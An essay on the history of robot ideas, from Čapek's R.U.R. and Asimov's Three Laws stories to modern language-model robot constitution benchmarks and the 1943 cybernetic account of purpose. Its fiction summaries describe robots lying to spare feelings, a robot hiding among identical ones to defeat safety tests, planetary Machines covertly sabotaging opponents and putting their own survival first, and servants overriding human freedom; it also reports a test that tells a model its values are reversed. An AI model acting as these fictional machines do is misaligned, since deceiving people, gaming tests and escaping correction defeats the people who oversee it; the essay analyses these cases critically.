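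American newspapers treated the play as a monster story from the start. The *New York Times* headed its review of 10 October 1922 "A Czechoslovak Frankenstein", and another newspaper, reprinted in Blackbird's *Russians at Large*, summarised the plot as an inventor going into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". Later writers have read it as a story about human extinction. Salem Press describes the fight between robots and people as a conflict between scientific achievement and the survival of the human race, and compares it with the threat of nuclear war. New Atlas, in *Robots got their name 100 years ago today* (2021), includes the *Terminator* films among the play's descendants.

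The robots in the play exterminate humanity, and Čapek wrote of a product escaping human control. But readers are wrong to call the product a machine and the play a forecast, because he found the idea of rebellious machines absurd. Humanity is also already dying out before the robots revolt, because no children are being born, and the play ends with two robots in love. In her chapter of the Čejková volume, *The Robot* (2023), the Czech theatre scholar Jana Horáková argues that Čapek did not see robots and humans as irreconcilable opposites.

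A reading close to the one Čapek gave in 1923 explains most of the play, though not the love scene. In this reading, several people with defensible aims together produce something that none of them can control. The factory, the armies and the extinction all follow from that, and it does not matter much whether the product is flesh or metal.

### From costumed actors to Eric

Horáková points out that robots on stage were always people pretending to be robots. Čapek's directions for the opening scene give them ordinary clothes, blank faces, a fixed stare and abrupt movements. In the later acts they wear belted linen blouses with a large brass number on the chest. The audience therefore saw living bodies that moved a little like machines, as Čapek intended.

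An amateur company in Hradec Králové gave the play's first performance on 2 January 1921, without waiting for the National Theatre in Prague, which had postponed its opening to 25 January. The amateurs performed in front of bold geometric shapes and oversized scientific instruments, according to *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* (Engelsberg Ideas). In Prague, Josef Čapek designed the costumes. Productions followed in New York in October 1922 and in London in the spring of 1923. Horáková (2013), in *Robot*, traces the productions of 1921 to 1924 and finds that they gradually moved the robot away from Čapek's intended metaphor for the state of humanity in the machine age.

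The vocabulary changed quickly too. The *Spectator* critic of May 1923 understood that Rossum had made living tissue, yet called the robots "living, intelligent, working machines" and, a few paragraphs later, simply machines. The American summary called them dummies, though neither writer had seen a metal robot.

The Society of Model Engineers invited the Duke of York to open its 1928 exhibition in London, but he declined. According to Michigan Public (2016), W. H. Richards, a veteran of the First World War, then proposed, "Let us have a mechanical man to open it." Richards and the engineer A. H. Reffell built a figure that looked like a knight in armour and named it Eric. They put the letters R.U.R. on its chest, where Čapek's robots had worn their numbers.

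Eric opened the exhibition at the Royal Horticultural Hall on 20 September. According to a report from that December in Popular Science's *In 1928, Eric the Robot promised the robo-butler of the future*, it rose "with a grinding, creaking noise" and its eyes lit up. The Science Museum Group, in *Replica of Eric, the first British robot*, says that thirteen electric motors let it stand and bow, and that it gave a four-minute speech and could answer up to sixty questions. Richards and Reffell kept its control system secret, so spectators could not tell how much of a sensible answer came from the machine.

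Eric toured Europe, the United States and Australia, and the New York press called it a nearly perfect man. It later disappeared, and a bomb destroyed its successor, George, in the Second World War. In 2016 the artist Giles Walker built a replica of Eric for the Science Museum in London.

New Atlas distinguishes the automata of earlier centuries, which were toys and curiosities, from robots, which after Čapek were workers. By that standard Eric was an automaton, although it was called a robot, because it did no work and its makers had built it for show. But Eric gave the public a definite picture of a robot, and by 1935 Čapek was complaining about steel robots that told the time and flew aeroplanes.

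### From a wronged worker to a faulty device

The new material also changed what it meant for a robot to go wrong. In the play, Domin blames robot cramp on a manufacturing flaw, while Helena attributes it to a soul. Fabry asks her whether she thinks a soul begins with the grinding of teeth. Kinyon notes that in both the cramp and Radius's later defiance, a robot refuses the task its master has given it. Čapek never settles whether Domin or Helena is right, but if Helena is, the company has been destroying workers for protesting.

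If Eric had stopped in the middle of its speech, everyone would have assumed a mechanical fault, such as a loose wire. Domin makes the same diagnosis in the play, where it is a convenient belief that may be false, but it is true of a machine made of motors and metal plates. There is then no reason to ask what people owe a robot, and the practical questions are whether it works and whether it is safe to stand near.

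The change also removed Čapek's best explanation for a revolt. His robots turn on people after some of them have learned pain and resentment, and a metal robot that feels neither needs another reason. Many writers still gave their robots feelings, and Jordan sees slaves struggling against their condition in robot stories as late as *Blade Runner*. Otherwise, the cause has to be a fault, a bad order or a careless design. Isaac Asimov, who was tired of stories about robots destroying their makers, set out to show that these are problems an engineer might hope to prevent.

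## Can built-in rules make a robot safe?

Isaac Asimov wrote his first robot story in 1939, when he was nineteen. He had read many magazine stories in which an inventor builds a robot and the robot kills him, and he disliked the plot. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that knowledge can be dangerous, but people usually respond by designing things better, as when they put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires. A robot is a manufactured product too, so its makers would presumably fit it with safeguards. Asimov called the expectation that a robot will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex".

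The first story, "Robbie", appeared in 1940. The reference publisher EBSCO summarises it as a tale of distrust that ends when a robot servant saves a family's daughter from death. The girl's mother wants to get rid of Robbie, but the father replies that the robot can't help being faithful and kind because its makers built it that way. The directors in *R.U.R.* also felt safe because of how their robots were designed, but they relied on what young Rossum had left out.

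John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, rejected "Robbie" but bought most of the robot stories that followed. Asimov traced the Three Laws to a conversation on 23 December 1940, when he described a plot about a mind-reading robot and Campbell listed three rules that any robot would have to follow. Asimov always credited Campbell, who answered that he had only picked out what Asimov's stories already assumed. Both accounts can be true, since an editor can notice a pattern that a writer has used without stating it.

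In paraphrase, the laws are:

- **First Law:** A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while a human being comes to harm.
- **Second Law:** A robot must do what people order, unless that would break the First Law.
- **Third Law:** A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

As written, the ranking is strict. Any harm to a person outweighs any order, and any order outweighs the robot's survival. Čapek's robots had no such ranking. The soldiers among them killed civilians on command, and nothing outranked the self-protection that Dr Gall gave some of the robots.

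The First Law forbids a robot to injure people and also requires it to rescue them from harm. A robot can avoid injuring people by standing still, but the duty to rescue them is far more demanding because somebody is always in some kind of danger. Asimov said he added this duty because of Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", in which people must not kill but need not try too hard to keep anyone alive. Much of the trouble in the later stories comes from the duty to rescue.

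### The robot that ran in circles

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) was the first story to state all three laws together. In it, a robot neither carries out its order nor gives up. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to Mercury to see whether an abandoned mining station can reopen. The photocells that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need a kilogram of selenium for the repair. Donovan sends Speedy, an expensive new robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy hasn't returned. Donovan has tracked its radio signal for two hours and found that it is roughly circling the pool.

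The men can't simply go and fetch it, because their suits protect them from direct sunlight for only about twenty minutes. They travel most of the way through tunnels, riding two ten-year-old robots. To calm public fears, the robots' makers built them to move only with a person on their shoulders. When the men get close, Speedy staggers about, recites Gilbert and Sullivan, proposes a game of catch and runs away.

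Powell finds the cause by asking Donovan exactly what he said. Donovan had told Speedy that they needed selenium, said where to find it, and added, "Go get it." He thought the errand was routine, so he didn't make the order urgent. In Asimov's robots, each law sets up a "potential" in the brain that pushes the robot towards an action or away from it, and a casual order produces a weak one. The manufacturer had also strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model, which cost as much as a battleship. Near the pool, volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide can eat away a robot's iron body. The danger increases as Speedy approaches, until the push away from the gas equals the pull of the order.

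Asimov gives no formula, but a simple model, which is only an illustration and does not come from the story, shows how such a balance works. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength *p*. The danger pushes it away with strength *k*/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the pool in metres and *k* combines the strength of the gas with the robot's aversion to danger. The two are equal when *p* = *k*/*r*², so the robot stops at

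*r* = √(*k*/*p*).

With *k* = 10,000 and *p* = 1, the robot stops 100 metres from the pool. It moves in if it is farther away, because the order is stronger than the danger, and moves out if it is closer, because the danger is stronger. Making the order four times as strong (*p* = 4) brings the robot only to 50 metres. To get it within 10 metres, Donovan would need an order a hundred times as strong as the first.

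The points at the balancing distance form a circle, and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. The model doesn't explain why Speedy keeps running instead of standing still. Powell's explanation is also vague on this, though he suspects that the balance has disrupted half the pathways in Speedy's brain, which would account for the singing.

The men first try to drive Speedy out by increasing the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when it is hot, so their robots throw two jars of it onto the ground behind Speedy. Speedy backs away from the gas and runs towards the men, but returns to its circle when the gas drifts off. In the model, raising *k* to 40,000 moves the balance out to 200 metres, and it moves back to 100 metres when *k* falls again. Powell realises that this method only shifts the circle, and that they need a rule that outweighs both forces.

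Powell walks into the sunlight until he is too far from the shade to get back alive, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The old robot he had been riding responds first. It sets off without a rider and ignores his order to stay away, because the First Law outweighs both its need for a rider and his order. Then Speedy recovers, apologises and carries Powell to safety. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and the robot returns in forty-two minutes.

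If Speedy had followed the laws as worded, none of this would have happened. The Third Law applies only where it doesn't conflict with the Second, so even a casual order should override self-preservation. But Speedy's brain adds up forces, and the wording only describes the usual result. The manufacturer changed one of those forces to protect its investment, apparently without considering what would happen when a customer gave a weak order.

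The First Law should also have sent Speedy to the pool from the start, since both men would die without the selenium. But Donovan never mentioned the danger, and a robot can't prevent a harm it doesn't know about. Powell's walk into the sun succeeds partly because it shows Speedy that someone is in danger.

### A robot that lies to spare people's feelings

The plot that Asimov had described to Campbell became "Liar!" (1941). A manufacturing accident has produced Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the man loves her too. It also tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both statements are false. Calvin discovers the lie when her colleague mentions that he is about to marry someone else.

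She works out that Herbie has been obeying the First Law. An ordinary robot sees only physical injuries, but Herbie can also see disappointment and humiliation, and it treats these as harm. So it tells people what they want to hear. The lies spare them pain for a day or two but hurt them much more afterwards. The First Law doesn't specify whether a robot should weigh present harm against future harm, or how.

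Herbie's failure is awkward for the laws because it comes from knowing more than other robots do. Other robots can follow the First Law fairly easily only because they miss most of the ways people suffer. Better information, which would have saved Speedy, makes Herbie's position worse.

Calvin then deliberately destroys Herbie. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in its assembly. Herbie knows the answer, but it also knows that they would be humiliated if a machine solved the problem for them and unhappy if it kept silent. Calvin repeats this dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses. Ranking the laws doesn't help, because answering and keeping silent would both break the same law.

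### What happens when someone weakens the First Law

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robots' duty to rescue people interferes with the researchers' work. Researchers at a space station sometimes expose themselves briefly to gamma rays, at doses that do them little harm. Robots keep rushing in to save them, and the rays ruin the robots' brains. The company therefore supplies a few robots, called Nestors, that may not injure people but need not protect them from harm.

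This modest-looking change removes the rule that was causing the trouble, but Calvin is horrified when she hears of it. She points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without this counting as injuring him, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight before it hit him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it and let the man die, because its remaining First Law would not require it to rescue him.

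The plot begins when an irritated physicist tells one of the modified Nestors to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two ordinary robots that look exactly like it. All sixty-three say they are normal, so Calvin has to identify the modified one by its behaviour.

In her first test, a weight drops towards a seated man. Every robot jumps forward to save him, including the one with no duty to do so, because it is imitating the others. For the next test, she tells the robots that electric cables between them and the man will kill them if they move. None of them moves. The missing Nestor has persuaded the rest that trying is pointless, because a robot that dies on the way can't save anyone.

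Calvin succeeds by testing what the robots know instead of what they are willing to do. She tells them that deadly gamma rays lie between them and the man, but uses harmless infrared. The ordinary robots can't tell the difference and stay in their seats. The modified Nestor, which has learned at the station to recognise types of radiation, sees that it is safe to move and starts forward. It then attacks Calvin because she has found it and it was ordered to stay lost.

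Few stories of the period treat the problem of testing a machine's safety as carefully as this one. A machine that knows it is being tested can behave like a safe one and influence how the safe ones behave. Dr Gall learned very little from examining Radius with a needle, even though Radius wasn't trying to pass the examination.

Asimov had approached the problem differently a year earlier in "Evidence". A politician named Stephen Byerley faces a rumour that he is a robot. Calvin explains that watching him keep the Three Laws would prove nothing, since a very good man would keep them too. Only breaking one would settle the matter, because it would show that he was human. Byerley then punches a heckler at a public meeting, which convinces the voters that he is human. Calvin later remarks that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot.

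### Machines that protect humanity by steering it

Byerley returns in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) as head of the world government. Four computers, called the Machines, now plan production for the whole planet, and war and unemployment have disappeared. But small things are going wrong. A steel company has made too much steel, a canal is behind schedule and a mercury mine is producing less than it should. Byerley discovers that people connected with these failures belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He suspects them of trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and wants to ban the society.

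Calvin gives him a different explanation. The Machines would have noticed any disobedience and allowed for it in their next instructions, so she concludes that they caused the errors themselves. They did it so that their opponents would lose their influential jobs without suffering much. The Machines serve humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law has become a duty to protect humanity. Humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed the Machines, so they must protect themselves first. Campbell and Asimov had put self-preservation last in the list of laws, but it now comes first, although nobody has rewritten the list.

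Nobody can check this reasoning. The Machines don't explain their plans, and Calvin thinks this is because an explanation might hurt people's pride. Her theory fits the facts, but so would a malfunction or the sabotage Byerley suspects. Byerley finds her conclusion horrible, while she thinks it may be wonderful, because people never controlled economic forces or wars anyway.

Her defence has some weight if the alternative really is another world war. But she must also trust that the Machines have judged correctly what is good for humanity, and the only reason she can give is that they were built to obey the First Law, as Herbie was.

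### Williamson's perfect servants

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in Campbell's magazine in July 1947. Its hero, Underhill, sells household robots in a small American town. A rival opens a shop there offering free trials of much better robots, called humanoids. These sleek black machines have come from another planet and follow a single directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

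The humanoids are polite and never tire, and they carry out the directive fully. They do all the driving and cooking because cars and kitchen knives are dangerous. They rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only a humanoid can open. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. The humanoids give people who remain unhappy a drug or, if necessary, a brain operation.

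Underhill's lodger, Sledge, is the humanoids' inventor. After a terrible war on his own planet, he wanted machines that nobody could use as weapons, so he made the directive impossible to change and protected the central equipment that controls every humanoid. He then found that he could not correct what he had made. He has been running from planet to planet ever since. With Underhill's help he builds a device to destroy the central equipment, but it fails. The humanoids operate on his brain and say that a tumour had been causing delusions. Sledge wakes up cheerful and praises them. Underhill, terrified, assures them that he is perfectly happy too, and sits in the car with his hands folded because he has nothing else to do.

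The machines obey literally, as the golem did when it caused a flood, but on a much larger scale. Norbert Wiener would soon use old tales of wishes granted literally to warn of similar dangers. Sledge's directive leaves out people's freedom and their wish to do something useful. Rabbi Loew could stop his golem, but nobody could correct Sledge's mistake, because he had made the directive impossible to change to keep people from misusing the machines.

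The word "obey" in the directive makes little difference, because the humanoids put safety first when an order conflicts with it, as Asimov's laws also require. Asimov's robots don't take over Powell's or Donovan's life, mostly because they interpret "harm" narrowly. They let the two men work on Mercury, which is hard to justify if a robot must never stand by while people risk being hurt.

Broadening Sledge's definition of harm to include misery and boredom would make the humanoids more intrusive, because it would give them more things to prevent while still letting them choose the method. They already count unhappiness as harm, and treat it by surgery. Their victims have no right to refuse help, and neither Williamson's directive nor Asimov's laws include one that would take priority over safety.

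In a later interview, Williamson said the story grew out of the feeling after the atomic bomb that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. The story's weakest part is how easily the takeover happens. Underhill's neighbours give up their property and independence with hardly a protest, although this would not have surprised Butler.

### Leinster's machine that answers every question

Murray Leinster imagined almost the opposite failure a year earlier. In "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), nearly every home has a "logic", a machine with a screen and keys, connected to a central store of information. People use it for news, telephone calls, accounts and homework. A tiny error on the assembly line produces one logic, Joe, that tries to be as useful as possible.

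Joe removes the blocks that stop logics from answering certain questions. It also combines facts that nobody has put together before, and it makes this service available on every other logic. A drunk man learns how to sober up at once. Another user gets a method for murdering his wife without being caught, and children get full answers to questions about sex. Joe wants nothing for itself and doesn't care what people do with the answers.

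The repairman who tells the story begs his company to shut down the central store. The company refuses, because business and government now depend on it and people have forgotten how to manage without it. He finds Joe, disconnects it and puts it in his cellar.

Williamson's humanoids override people's wishes for their own good, while Joe grants any wish, whoever it hurts. An engineer who fixed one of these faults by making the machine more cautious or more helpful would move it towards the other. A machine can understand each request perfectly, as Joe does, and still endanger everybody. Its users' wishes conflict, so somebody has to decide which ones it should serve. The Second Law doesn't settle this, since it requires obedience to human beings without specifying whose orders come first.

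### Turing's traffic light

In 1950 Alan Turing answered an argument about rules of conduct. It held that a person who lived by a definite set of such rules would be no better than a machine, but that no such set exists, so people can't be machines. Turing pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow, because even if everything that lives by such rules is a machine, there may be other machines that don't.

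Turing accepted the premise, however, that nobody can write rules covering what a person should do in every conceivable situation. "With all this I agree," he wrote. For example, a driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both lights appear together, the driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later.

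Turing separated rules of conduct, which people can think about and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man squeaks when someone pinches him. A person or a machine could run entirely on laws of behaviour even though nobody could list complete rules for its conduct. Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines, not discussing how to make them safe. But his concession that nobody could list complete rules counts against the hope of making a machine safe by giving it a short list of precepts. His distinction also fits Speedy's case rather well. The Three Laws as Powell recites them are rules of conduct, while the potentials in Speedy's brain follow laws of behaviour, and the two don't quite match.

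Ranking the rules, an obvious reply to Turing, solves only the first half of his example. If red outranks green, the driver stops, as Turing had already assumed. He expected the difficulty to come afterwards, perhaps when the lights stay stuck and an ambulance is waiting behind. A ranking helps when two different rules clearly apply and conflict, but it can't determine whether hurt feelings count as harm or which of two people in danger to save when the robot can reach only one.

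A strict ranking also gives the top rule unlimited weight, so a small risk of a cut finger can outweigh everything a person wants to do. Asimov's potentials avoid this by letting a strong lower rule offset a weak higher one, but this is also why Speedy gets stuck going in a circle.

Researchers still use Asimov's scheme as a point of comparison. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes the priorities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a network in which one instruction or value can outrank another. Asimov's laws are ranked in a single order, but these networks can contain loops, where A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so the model has no consistent way to satisfy them all. *ABHBench* (2026), a test based on dilemmas between people and androids, takes its three measures, harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation, from the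 Three Laws. It scores each one separately and drops the ranking because of the conflicts it can cause.

### Testing written rules on modern robots

For decades no one could test the laws, because no one knew how to put them into a machine. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), quotes roboticists who were asked about this in 2009 and replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" With language models, engineers can now write rules in ordinary English, place them at the start of a request and let the model apply them. The researchers call such a list of rules a constitution.

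A test called ASIMOV draws on several kinds of material. One part uses photographs of ordinary homes and offices to which an image generator has added something hazardous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. Another uses injury reports from American hospitals, and a third contains moral dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. In one example, a recycling robot is told to crush rubbish with its gripper and ignore a child who is watching. The model has to judge whether an instruction like this breaks its constitution, and the score is how often its answer matches human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. Guessing would be right about half the time.

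The researchers ran each constitution in two ways. In the normal mode, the model simply applied the rules. In the adversary mode, they first told it that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. This was meant to show how much of the guidance comes from the rules themselves and how much the model supplies. These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

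| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules derived from science fiction, after two rounds | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules derived from images, after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the constitutions in the table make little difference. The 1.5-point gap between the Three Laws and no constitution is weak evidence that the laws help, because the model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage from being asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was desirable. On the hospital questions alone, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A set of only six generated rules did better with both models, raising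 Gemini's score to 94.7%.

The difference between the constitutions is much clearer in the adversary mode. Reversing the model's values lowers the score by 20 points with the Three Laws and by about 7 with the 128 rules. A model needs a sense of good and bad to decide what "harm" means, but it hardly needs one to apply a rule against leaving a fenced area. Asimov's laws are short because they leave most of these judgments to the robot, and Herbie and the humanoids went wrong because such judgments were left to them.

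The 128 rules run to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, which makes them slow for a robot to process and hard for people to review. Sermanet and colleagues generated much of this text by automatic amendment, in which a language model invents a case where a rule fails and then rewrites the rule to cover it. In one such case, a robot surgeon refuses to perform a life-saving operation because the First Law forbids it to injure a human being. The amended law allows an injury that minimises overall harm.

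This is close to the task Turing thought nobody could finish, and the results are mixed. Ten rounds of amendment raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, but lowered the average for the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The surgery case may show why. Letting a model weigh harms against one another is sensible, but it leaves more to the model's judgement, and its values may be bad.

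The researchers also tested a model live over a video call, asking it to approve or reject simple actions on a table. It correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The researchers concluded that no perfect constitution exists and that a robot needs common sense to interpret its rules. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a companion test built from science fiction plots, reports agreement of up to 95.8% with a small group of people. In both studies the models judged descriptions and pictures, which is easier than acting safely in a moving world.

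Even a rule that involves no conflicting values or vague words like "harm" can be hard to apply to what a robot sees. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models explicit physical limits, for example that a robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. Across 164 such tasks, the models of September 2025 broke the limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. They made the most mistakes about what a particular gripper could hold. More time to reason and extra training on similar problems both reduced the errors.

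*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a different sort of test for Google DeepMind's newer robot models. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The Three Laws don't require a robot to ask for help. If they did, Speedy could have turned back at the first trace of gas and asked Donovan how urgently he needed the selenium.

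## How can a machine have a purpose at all?

Asimov's Speedy has an order to follow and competing forces in his brain, but the story is vague about how those forces could give him a purpose. In 1943, the year after "Runaround" appeared, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose for real machines as well as animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the device had to forecast where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

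Scientists had come to distrust *teleology*, which means explaining something by its purpose. Saying that a cat runs in order to catch a mouse seems to make a future event, the catch, the cause of the running. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to keep the idea of purpose without this backward causation.

### Sorting behaviour from the outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers only how an object changes in relation to its surroundings, and deliberately ignores what is inside it. The paper calls any such change behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind.

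"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that steers itself into a ship has a goal in this sense. The idea comes from voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth but does not choose each muscle movement.

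On this definition, a machine can be useful without being purposeful. People build roulette wheels to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands go round without heading for any final condition. The person holding a gun decides whether to aim it at a target or fire at random. A target-seeking torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful", in the paper's phrase, because it steers itself.

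They then divided purposeful behaviour according to whether signals from the goal guide it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim, while a torpedo keeps adjusting its course. Some guided behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. To hit a moving target with a stone, a person must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow is harder still. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

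The snake's strike is a problem for this scheme because the paper lists it as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback from the goal. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in living things, resolves this by distinguishing a signal that only starts a movement from signals that keep correcting it. This seems to be the intended distinction, but the paper uses one word for both.

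### How feedback reaches a goal or misses it

In *negative feedback*, a machine uses the measured gap between its present state and a goal to reduce that gap. The governor that Butler admired on steam engines works this way. The 1943 paper contains no equations, but a very simple one shows the principle. Suppose a machine measures its error, meaning its distance from the goal, and at each step makes a correction equal to *g* times the error. Then

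next error = (1 − *g*) × present error.

If the error starts at 10 and *g* = 0.5, the machine removes half the error each time, and the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. If *g* = 1, it reaches the goal in one step. If *g* = 2.2, the errors are 10, −12, 14.4, where the minus sign means the machine is on the other side of the goal. It moves in the right direction every time but ends up farther away, because each correction is more than twice as big as it should be. The machine closes in on the goal only if *g* is between 0 and 2. If *g* is negative, the machine moves away from the goal from the start, which engineers call positive feedback.

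Late information can do the same damage as excessive correction. With *g* = 1.2, the machine settles quickly, with errors of 10, −2 and 0.4. But suppose it always corrects the error from one step earlier and begins with two readings of 10. The errors are then 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1. When the error is only −2, the machine is correcting the earlier error of 10, so it swings to −14.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine of this sort that follows a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compared it with a patient who has damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient looks normal at rest, but when he or she lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. In Wiener's account, which Nahas quotes, he and Bigelow had noticed the problem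 in machines and asked Rosenblueth whether any patients had it. Rosenblueth immediately replied that patients with this condition, known as purpose tremor, did.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison with machines was productive because it gave physiologists something to test. But the resemblance alone can't show what has gone wrong in a patient's brain, since corrections that are too strong produce similar swings to corrections that come too late.

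Feedback also deals with the worry about backward causation. A torpedo turns because of the gap it detects now, so the future collision doesn't have to cause the turn. The torpedo can therefore have a goal and miss it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" went further and claimed that purpose is quite independent of causality, which Nahas reasonably finds more radical than necessary.

### Richard Taylor's objection

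Feedback is a fairly precise idea, but the paper's definition of purpose mentions only a final condition, which covers much more than feedback. *Philosophy of Science* (1950), the journal that had published the original paper, printed an attack on it, a reply and a rejoinder in its October issue. The critic, Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that even the definition of behaviour was too broad, because a still object would count as behaving if the things around it moved.

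Nahas reports two of Taylor's other examples. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Day has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time to an event, so it ought to be purposeful. A roulette wheel ought to become purposeful as soon as someone adds a weight that makes it stop in the same place. Yet neither has gained a purpose. If any result can count as a goal, nearly everything has a purpose, but if only some results count, the observer has to choose among them. Taylor doubted that anyone could do this for a lifeless object without secretly bringing in human purposes.

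In their reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their earlier paper seemed to contain hardly anything "to which he does not emphatically object". According to Nahas, they did add a class of passive purposeful behaviour, which includes a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel, and so accepted one of Taylor's absurd cases as a real one. But they insisted that scientists must be able to recognise purpose from what an object does, without speculating about its insides.

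Their best example, which *The Things We Do* quotes, is a car that chases a man. The car may have a human driver or an automatic device that detects the man and steers after him. Either way, an observer can see that the car is chasing the man, and the man is in danger. The example is convincing because the car turns whenever the man does, so the chase contains many small tests. The broken clock would fail such a test, because if someone moved its hands to ten o'clock, they would stay there.

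Taylor admitted in his rejoinder that he should have offered his own account of purpose, and gave one. He argued that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also noted that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined almost the same theory in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

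Perry had found another difficulty, which Nahas retells. Someone can search a room for a pin that isn't there. The search plainly has a purpose, but there is no pin for the searcher to reach "a definite correlation" with. Taylor's account handles this easily, because people can want things that aren't there. It is less successful at excluding machines. If a man can hold a belief about a chair without thinking of it, Taylor would need some further reason to deny that a torpedo can hold one about a ship.

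This exchange shows that purpose can't be defined as a final condition, but defining it as control by feedback mostly works. An observer can test for feedback by pushing the object off course or moving its target, so the result doesn't depend only on how the observer describes the object. Taylor was right that purpose in this sense is very common, though that doesn't make it imaginary. A marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it, and the simple formula above could describe either a marble or a torpedo.

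Observers can still pick the wrong goal. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects of its actions on its own inputs, not around the effects an onlooker notices. A thermostat, for example, responds only to the temperature at its own sensor, although people say that it keeps the room warm. A candle held near the sensor can make it turn off the heating in a freezing room. To discover this, the observer has to know what the machine senses, the sort of internal detail that the 1943 paper had set aside.

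Speedy raises the same difficulty. Someone who tested it by pushing it off course would have concluded that its goal was to stay on a circle, though no one had ordered or wanted this.

Whose purpose the machine pursues is also an open question. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas discusses, objected that this approach confuses serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo sinks ships because a navy wants them sunk. Nahas agrees, and argues that all purposes in artefacts come from the living agents who make or use them. This distinction isn't needed to predict what the torpedo will do, because feedback is enough for that. It matters more for deciding who is responsible for a machine's goal, a subject Wiener took up in his later warnings.

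### Ashby's homeostat

Rosenblueth and colleagues expected engineers to build robot animals from metal and vacuum tubes, with rudimentary learning and memory. They thought that later engineers, who understood proteins better, might copy an animal's structure as well, which is closer to what Čapek had imagined. "The ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat," they wrote. Within a few years, two British researchers had built machines from metal and vacuum tubes.

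The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how an animal learns. A kitten's first reactions to a fire are chaotic, but later it stays a comfortable distance away. A thermostat can't improve like this, because its maker has to connect it correctly at the start. Ashby thought a machine might find the right connections for itself, and in the late 1940s he built the homeostat to show how.

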